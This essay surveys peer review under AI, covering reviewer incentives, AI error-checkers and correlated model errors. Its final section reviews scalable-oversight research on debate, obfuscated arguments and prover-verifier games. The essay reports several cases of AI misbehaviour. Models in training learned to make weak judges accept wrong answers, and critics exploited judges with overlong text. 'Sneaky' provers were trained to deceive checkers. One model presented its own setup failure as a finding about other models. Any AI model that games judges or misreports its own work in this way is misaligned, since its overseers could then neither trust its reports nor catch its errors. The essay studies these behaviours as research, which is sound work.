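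In Bergstrom and Gross's model, more desk rejection helps authors, readers and reviewers when there is a single leading journal and its editor judges papers reasonably well. When several journals share the same reviewers, each journal gets the full benefit of a review but bears only part of the harm from tiring the reviewer. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect journals to desk-reject too few papers.

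### Delay, fees and quotas as filters

Waiting is part of *c*, the cost of submitting, so slow journals deter some weak papers. In the example above, a delay that increased *c* by half would mean a paper needed at least a 30 percent chance of acceptance to be worth submitting, up from 20 percent. An editor might therefore hesitate to make decisions faster, since quick rejections encourage people to submit weak papers.

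Waiting is a poor way to filter out weak papers because how much a delay hurts authors depends on their situation as well as the paper's quality. A doctoral student with one good result may need an acceptance before applying for jobs, whereas a group that uses AI to write dozens of papers can wait for all of them at once. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) lists stalled dissertations, disputes over priority and findings that nobody builds on while they await publication among the harms of delay. It also cites a survey in which conservation biologists reported a median wait of 14 weeks and considered six weeks reasonable.

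Preprints reduce some of these harms, but they also make delay a weaker filter. Authors can claim credit immediately, so a long wait deters them less, and unchecked work can influence people before a referee sees it. Witnesses cited Toner-Rodgers's study in Congress although no journal had accepted it. Deliberate delay therefore doesn't stop unreliable papers from circulating, though it still keeps reliable ones out of journals.

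Submission fees deter weak papers without making anyone wait. Achim's model supports fees that rise with a paper's scope, but Bergstrom and Gross argue that in practice fees favor authors at rich institutions. They also argue that a journal that raises its fees may lose its best authors, who have a good chance of acceptance elsewhere and gain little from facing fewer competitors.

Quotas make authors choose which of their papers to submit. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health began limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Like a fee, a quota relies on what authors know about their own work, but its effect does not depend on their wealth. However, it penalizes people who have many good ideas, and groups can get around it by submitting under different members' names.

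Another kind of quota limits how many papers people can submit based on how many reviews they have done. If a paper goes to two journals before acceptance and each uses three reviewers, it needs six reviews, so three coauthors would owe two each. This would balance the total supply of reviews with demand, but it would not ensure that each paper got a competent reviewer. A journal could receive every review it was owed and still find nobody able to judge a proof like Mochizuki's.

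### Paying reviewers and keeping their work

Paying reviewers would let journals recruit more of them when submissions rise, which could break the feedback loop that Bergstrom and Gross describe. In an interview published as *The Peer Review System Is Caught in a Self-Reinforcing Cycle* (2026), they argue that payment needs less coordination than other reforms, because one journal can start and others would have to follow if it worked. They expect a greater benefit if universities judged job candidates by their best two or three papers instead of the number they publish, though that change would be harder to make.

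Early results on paying reviewers are encouraging but modest. When the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250, 53 percent accepted the invitation, compared with 48 percent of those offered nothing. At those rates, the journal would pay $13,250 per 100 invitations for five additional acceptances, or $2,650 each, because most of the money would go to people who would have agreed anyway. Bergstrom and Gross also warn that payment could drive away volunteers who think their effort is worth more than the fee.

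Journals could also waste less of the reviewing they already get. If three journals reject a paper and a fourth accepts it, and each consults two referees, eight people have written reports, and each journal usually sees only its own two. Some journals, including *PLOS Biology*, let reviews follow a paper to its next journal. *Publishing Without Journals* goes further and proposes an open archive in which reviews carry their authors' names. The mathematician Michael Goldman also thinks that his field can do without journals, as Goldman (2026) argues in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*

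Naming reviewers would give them credit for checking, but fewer people might agree to review. In a randomized trial at the *BMJ* in 1999, 35 percent of reviewers declined to review when the journal asked to reveal their names to the authors, compared with 23 percent of those who could stay anonymous. Reviewers may have feared offending a colleague who would later judge their work. A public record could avoid this by listing what a reviewer checked without the reviewer's name, but readers would then have to trust the editor's account of the reviewer's competence.

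Such a record would be especially useful in mathematics if it listed checks of individual steps. The nine mathematicians who examined the disproof of the unit distance conjecture came close to this by describing which parts they were qualified to assess. An editor with similar notes on a long proof could see which lemmas nobody had checked and ask a specialist to spend a day on one of them instead of months on the whole paper.

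## AI systems that look for errors in research

An AI system can read a paper in minutes, is always available, and has been trained on material from almost every field. If such systems also found errors reliably, they could do the checking that editors struggle to get from specialists. The fourth premise would then be false for ordinary papers as well as for formal proofs.

### A search for false theorems

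In October 2026, five researchers published the results of a search for errors in papers from the preprint server arXiv. They did the study for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. The model GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Tim Gehrunger, one of the five, summarizes the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The paper counts in the table are calculated from his percentages.

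| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% (234) | 60.58% (83) |
| Edge case: clear intent, but a gap in the wording | 27.90% (183) | 21.90% (30) |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% (200) | 16.06% (22) |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% (39) | 1.46% (2) |

The rate of major errors fell by three quarters, but the later rate is based on only two cases in 137 papers. At the earlier rate, about eight of those papers would have had major errors, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would have been about 1 percent. The fall is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because the true later rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent. The share of papers with any counterexample, which is based on many more cases, fell from 64 to 39 percent.

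Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. Many colleagues have told him that they now do this before posting a paper. He adds that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. The rate could therefore have fallen because papers contain fewer errors or because the model misses more of them. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting the same errors in proofs written by people and by AI, and comparing how many the model finds.

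The search could not find every kind of error. If a theorem is true but its published proof is wrong, no counterexample exists. Other claims, such as the unit distance conjecture, are false, but no single example can disprove them. Papers in the top row of the table may therefore still contain serious mistakes.

A model's counterexamples also need confirming. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), AI models worked on 200 randomly sampled conjectures in three passes and produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. When a model rechecked the results of the first two passes, it rejected between 15 and 20 percent of them. The first pass produced only 49 of the 70 counterexamples, so one failed search for a counterexample is weak evidence that a conjecture is true.

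### AI reviewers in other fields

A single example rarely refutes a claim about data, so researchers test AI reviewers in empirical fields with planted errors or experts' opinions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and more general matters, at three levels of severity. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered papers and clean copies. Most had false-positive rates below 10 percent on the clean copies, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false alarms.

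One of the twelve, SKEPTHICAL, retrieves cited papers to see whether they support a claim, checks mathematics with computer algebra and runs code to test numbers. It was the best at detecting false citations in astrophysics, but in machine learning it did no better than the best single language model. The models' built-in knowledge of the machine-learning literature seems to be better, so looking up the papers may have added less.

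False alarms in mathematics may arise partly because a serious error can look like a misprint. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, notes that both can involve only a couple of symbols and that models tend to confuse them. A missing minus sign may be a typo that every reader corrects, or it may invalidate the argument, as it did in the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew. The report also warns that AI-written arguments rarely contain surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find.

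Older systems missed many errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which five models judged 2,400 answers that researchers had deliberately made worse. On average, the models missed the change in more than half of them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* reports that, in tests on whole manuscripts, automated checkers caught far too few significant errors to serve as a filter. Those tests predate the models of late 2026, which may do much better.

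For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists scored 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The scoring took 469 hours, or nearly six hours per paper. An editor would not need to examine reviews so thoroughly, but sorting good criticisms from bad ones still takes expert time.

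*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. The paper also cites two journal comparisons that disagree with each other. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

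These comparisons assess the quality of reviews, which depends only partly on finding errors. A detailed, fair and well-argued review can still miss a mistake that invalidates the paper. Planting errors in papers tests error detection more directly, but only for mistakes that are visible in the text, which may not include invented data.

AI reviewers can also recheck work that referees have approved, which people rarely have time to do. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published papers on AI. Gehrunger recommends that mathematicians check their older papers with AI.

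### Reviews that AI already writes

Some conferences use AI reviewers openly. King and Worthington describe the largest case, the AI conference AAAI-26, which added one labeled AI review to the human reviews for each of 22,977 papers. People also submit AI-generated reviews under their own names. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews for a major AI conference.

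Bans on using language models in peer review have limited effect. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers that year. The organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that prohibited language models or to one that allowed limited help from them. In a later survey, 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5 percent of those allowed limited help admitted a use that their policy prohibited. Only 1,486 people answered, so the true shares could be quite different.

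The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. This could mean that AI help does little harm, or that the two groups used AI in similar ways regardless of the policy. If referees consult the same model, an editor who receives three reports may have fewer than three independent opinions.

### When two checks amount to one

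Consider two checkers that each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both will overlook the same error 4 percent of the time, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 20 percent, and the second check adds nothing. For cases in between,

share missed by both = *m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the pair misses 12 percent, three times as much as independent checkers would.

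Evidence from forecasting suggests that ρ, the correlation between AI checkers' misses, could be high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If misses in checking were correlated to the same degree, two models would both miss about 16 percent of errors, and two people would both miss 6 to 9 percent. This is only an illustration, since forecasting is a different task and the models are old.

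Models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between accurate models, so better models may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder for another model to catch.

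How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. Across four pairs answering difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2 to 47 percent. Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because models that otherwise have little in common can choose the same tempting wrong option.

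Asking more models does not solve the problem if their answers are put to a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, though 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer about as often. Someone who could test each model's answer would still find the right one in nearly every case, whereas a vote misses it whenever most of the models share a mistake.

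A model's confidence is also an unreliable sign that its answer is correct. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, and each gave them consistently when asked repeatedly.

Most of this evidence compares models that answer a question separately. A checker instead sees the producer's answer and argument, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that the studies of shared errors it reviews did not test this case. Seeing the answer could make the checker more likely to repeat the producer's errors, because language models, especially small ones, tend to conform to answers they are shown. However, in one small study the paper cites, three AI judges from different model families disagreed on about half of the claims and made complementary errors. Choosing a checker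 from another developer is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Debate and other structured methods are meant to make the checker more effective by changing how it questions the producer.

### Models that prefer their own work

A model may also rate its own work too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse.

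Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that chooses its own answer may be right to do so. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking cases in which the model's answer is known to be wrong and comparing how often the model favors it with how often it favors an equally wrong answer from another model. If the model favors its own wrong answers more often, that suggests self-preference rather than ordinary difficulty in telling good answers from bad.

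A model can also misread the results of its own work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models received 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to planning research. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers graded the output by the standards they apply to employees.

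*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard.

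In the October round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that a similar model might well have approved. Hong and colleagues report that it ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their work, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a flaw in its own setup. The tasks came from a single organization and mostly did not involve reviewing papers, so they cannot show how often an AI reviewer would make such a misjudgement.

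A check depends less on the model's judgment when the model uses tools. If SKEPTHICAL recalculates a number by running code, the result does not depend on how plausible the model rates the original number. AI-led reproduction of published studies does the same for a whole analysis. But the model still chooses what to run, and may never test an assumption that it shares with the paper.

### What a warning and a clean report are worth

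Suppose that 60 of 1,000 papers contain a major error, close to MathArena's earlier rate. A checker that catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound papers will flag 48 flawed papers and 94 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false.

If each warning comes with a counterexample, people can often find the 48 bad papers quickly. A confirmed counterexample shows that the theorem as stated is false, no matter which model found it or how many other models had approved the proof. A warning that a statistical method is unsuitable can't be confirmed this way, and an expert may need hours to decide whether it is right. The checker then creates 142 new tasks for the people whose work it was supposed to reduce.

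The remaining 858 papers get a clean report, but 12 of them contain a major error. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a major error from 6 percent to 1.4 percent. That would be useful if editors knew that the checker caught 80 percent of errors. If it caught only 30 percent, about the share that medical referees found in the experiments with planted errors, a clean report would lower the chance only to 4.7 percent.

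The true detection rate is hard to know for the papers that matter most here. A rate measured with planted errors may not apply to a paper by an AI system that tends to miss the same errors as the checker. Authors can also learn to satisfy a checker, and *AI for Auto-Research* warns that automated reviews can be lenient or open to manipulation. Checks also become less informative when honest authors follow Gehrunger's sensible advice to run one before posting. Their papers improve, but once an author has revised a paper until a checker finds nothing, the checker has missed every error that remains, so an editor who runs it again will learn little.

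## Scalable oversight: helping a weaker judge check a stronger system

An editor who gets a warning from an AI reviewer still has to decide whether the warning is right. Scalable oversight is the study of how to make such decisions reliable when the judge, either a person or a less capable AI system, could not assess the work alone. More capable systems help the judge, but they may be mistaken or argue for a false answer.

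Researchers test these methods on questions with known answers, using judges who lack the knowledge to find those answers themselves. If nobody could answer the questions, researchers would have no way to tell whether the judge's verdict was right.

### Breaking a task into checkable parts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes one method, "factored cognition", in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that people can each solve in a manageable time. For example, 1,000 people could check a 1,000-step proof by spending 15 minutes on one step each. That takes 250 hours of work, as it would for one expert reading at the same pace. The method helps more with a lack of expertise than with a lack of time, because each person needs to understand only one step.

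In a related proposal, amplification, a person splits a question into parts, saves time by giving most of them to AI assistants, and combines the answers. A new model learns to imitate the person and the assistants working together, then serves as the assistant for harder questions. An error learned at one stage could carry over to the next.

A judge who checks a task in parts also has to check how the parts fit together. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Some debaters made a series of correct claims that together suggested a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question about which overall answer was better, given the answers to the parts, so that the judge could examine how the parts combined as well as the parts themselves.

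### Models that write critiques

People can often recognize a flaw that they could not have found themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics also reported problems that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticize, so it is unclear whether checking gets easier as models improve.

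Someone also has to sort the real errors from the false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes training a separate model to do this. The model takes one proposed error at a time and predicts whether it justifies rejecting the work.

Elasky and colleagues used five pairs of AI models to test how much a critic helps a judge. The stronger model in each pair solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw only the solution and the stronger model's defense of it. In the other condition, the judge also saw comments from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution.

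For three pairs, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no detectable gain. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs without a gain, the judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion and trust or ignore it instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so their effects can't be separated.

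Letting the author and the critic rebut each other made no measurable difference. A single critique may be enough when the judge can test it, for example by running a program on an input that supposedly breaks it. Further replies should matter more when the critique is hard to judge.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. After training, people can ask either system for an answer without holding a debate.

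"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on vacation, with one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. If both systems argue as well as possible, the debate follows the single line of argument that matters most and stops at a point the judge can assess.

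The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they use complexity theory to show how much an opponent could add in principle. Suppose that a judge *H* can quickly evaluate a question *q* together with any statements about it, and outputs 1 for yes. A single system can prove that the answer is yes if

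there is an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1.

Here *x* is a certificate, so this describes the class NP. If an opponent may reply with a statement *y*, the first system can win whenever

there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y*.

An opposing system lets the judge check claims that have no known short proof. For example, if one system claims that no selection from 100 numbers adds up to a given total, the other can refute it by producing a selection that does.

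If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in a much larger class, PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, two systems could debate how many primes there are below 10¹⁸. One states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about 60 halvings only one number is left. The judge has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

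The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly. In these examples, the opponent has to know the correct count for every range, or be able to search about 10³⁰ selections. Debate reduces the judge's work, but it may still require an impossible amount of work from the debaters.

In a simple first experiment, two systems revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an AI judge that could see only a few of them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

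### A debate over one flawed step

Suppose that an AI system has written a proof of 1,024 numbered lines, each of which follows from at most two earlier ones. A second system, the challenger, looks for a line that does not follow, and names line 612. The judge reads that line and the two it relies on:

- Line 340: *N* is divisible by 4.
- Line 571: *N* is divisible by 6.
- Line 612: By lines 340 and 571, *N* is divisible by 24.

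The challenger points out that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The judge agrees that the step is invalid, and the challenger wins. The judge has read three lines, or about 0.3 percent of the proof, without needing to know what *N* is or what the theorem says. If the challenger had objected to a valid line, the judge would have seen that it follows, and the challenger would have lost.

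In a longer debate, the author could try to repair the step by claiming that *N* is also divisible by 8, which together with line 571 would be enough. The challenger could then dispute that claim, and the judge would again need to read only a few lines.

The amount of reading hardly grows with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation of *s* steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. They prove that the judge needs to read at most

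log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits the challenger needs to name a step. The other three bits are the step's claimed result and its two inputs. For about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits in total. Each line of a written proof contains more than one bit, but the judge still reads only a line number and three lines.

If each debate took a judge 10 minutes, the 719 manuscripts left from OpenAI's October release would need about 120 hours of judging, instead of the 29,000 hours estimated earlier for reading them in full. But this works only if the challenger finds every serious error and the judge recognizes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes in its guarantees how often a person carries out a check incorrectly. If three judges each misjudged one disputed line in 20, and their mistakes were independent, their majority vote would be wrong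 about 0.7 percent of the time.

A proof already written in Lean does not need a debate, because the kernel checks every line. Debate would be more useful for arguments in ordinary prose, where a person has to judge each step.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

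A simple example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest system could argue that it is prime by dividing all possible factors into ranges and asserting that each range contains none. At least one of these assertions is false, but the challenger would have to factor the number to identify which one, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

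Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. The physics debates worried them more, where they could construct similar arguments for every question they studied. A judge who examined individual steps would nearly always find them correct, just as in an honest argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it.

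They conclude that judges can trust a long argument only if it is still short enough for debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't invalidate it. Mathematical proofs are usually not robust, since one false step can invalidate everything that follows. The challenger in the debate about *N* won because it could find line 612. If it had known only that the theorem was false, it would have had no specific error to show the judge.

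### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the second system no longer has to find the error. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further.
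4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges one small claim, and the protocol compares the verdict with the estimator's probability.

The prover gets a larger reward when the estimator's probabilities are further off, but only if it correctly predicts the direction of the error. A dishonest prover that cannot find its own false step therefore gains little. Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator can give each a 25 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the false step among four more subclaims in the next round, the estimate will be off by only about 6 points.

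The estimator can thus defeat an argument by expressing reasonable doubt about many of its parts. To keep it from defeating correct arguments in the same way, the protocol requires them to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if the following holds whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong:

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so a 1 percent chance of error in each study means at most a 4 percent chance that the claim is wrong. If an argument needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1 percent chance of error in each subclaim could make the conclusion worthless.

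If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them. Rejecting them is safe but makes the protocol poorly suited to mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for uncertain empirical ones.

An earlier version of their proof defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

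### Debates with human judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Short debates about a long text did not help judges in 2022, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. This may show only that debaters are good at finding relevant passages. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently help.

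Carro and colleagues then ran experiments with 507 non-experts as judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each defended a different statement.

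The share of judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. In consultancy, where one copy argued for a single answer that might be wrong, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate result is encouraging but weak, because those judges happened to start below 50 percent and ended only 7.6 points above chance. Choosing again at random would also have improved their score.

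More confident judges were right more often. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3 percent of judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 75 percent among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Those judges made up only 27.6 percent of the total. Combining several judges' votes also helped. When votes counted in proportion to confidence, the share of correct group decisions rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate in a group brought no further improvement.

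AI judges benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a change that could be due to chance. A debate that helps people may therefore not help a model that judges in their place.

People are also sensitive to how debaters present their arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, the researchers changed how one side argued but kept the facts of the story the same. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers used only altered debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average effect of such changes is probably smaller. But training a system to win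 debates would push it to find the changes that work.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two disagreeing systems work together to reduce a complicated dispute to simple questions that a weak judge can check. This relies less on persuasion, but it requires both systems to help find the questions that would expose their mistakes.

### Training a model through debate

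In the experiments above, the models had not been trained for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model earned rewards when the judge accepted its answers. It soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

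In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected an answer. The judge remained reliable for much longer than in ordinary training. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent in ordinary training and 77.3 percent when the correct answers determined the rewards. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap caused by relying on a weak judge. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is perhaps more important because people without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

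The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect that, without a restriction of this kind, debate training will by default teach systems to mislead the judge. They have not yet tested the method on the tasks that need it most, where nobody can verify the answers.

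### Training models to write checkable answers

Even a correct answer may be too obscure to check, as Henry Cohn complained of AI mathematics. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right can make its solutions harder to follow. They therefore trained it against a small model, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

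1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions.

As training progressed, people with limited time, who had played no part in the training, became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method thus makes honest work easier to check, but it also produces a system better at deceiving people.

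Requiring one model to be both correct and easy to follow can make it less accurate. This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by training a separate translator. One model solves the problem, and the translator rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. Applied to research, this would divide the work as Cohn's complaint suggests, with one system finding a proof and another making it usable. The translation could still differ from the original, so readers would need to check the version they rely on.

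### Learning from a weaker teacher

The methods described so far give the judge an argument to examine. Barnes and Christiano note that people and models also gain knowledge by generalizing from many examples, without a step-by-step argument. Weak-to-strong training is meant for this kind of knowledge. A weaker supervisor labels examples as well as it can, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn the pattern behind the labels instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Burns and colleagues as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

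Whether a strong model can learn to outperform a weaker supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the supervisor mislabels 20 percent of research papers at random, the errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so it could become better at judging papers than the supervisor. But if the supervisor always approves papers with polished writing, the model may learn to do the same. Even when the training succeeds, it gives people no way to check a particular answer, so they would have to trust the model based on its record on questions whose answers they already know.

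### When the gap between judge and system widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated *G* beats one rated *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points lower than their opponent is expected to win about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues gave each model a general rating and estimated how well models of different strengths would do in games that represent oversight, including debate.

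In debates about factual questions, judges improved as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. This suggests that a capable judge can remain effective against very persuasive systems. But with a 400-point gap in general ability between judge and debater, the estimated success rate was only 51.7 percent, close to the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing.

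Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of three checks succeeded 90 percent of the time, the chain would succeed 73 percent of the time. Their estimated success rates generally fell as the final system became stronger.

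The judge's own ability may matter more than the size of the gap between the judge and the system being checked. In experiments with very small models, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that better judges were fooled less deeply, but could not formally separate this effect from that of the gap. If this finding holds for people, training judges would help even as AI systems move further ahead of them.

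### Questions a narrow judge cannot settle

Debate and decomposition are well suited to narrow experts because the judge has to settle only one small question rather than know the whole subject. They can still fail if that question requires concepts the judge lacks. In the abc dispute, Scholze and Stix objected to one specific step, as a good challenger should, but outsiders could not judge the objection without learning Mochizuki's theory.

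Explaining the theory might not help enough. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. The experts' argument is short because it relies on concepts they trust partly from long experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI systems, whose reasoning may be short even when the version a person could judge is too long to write out.

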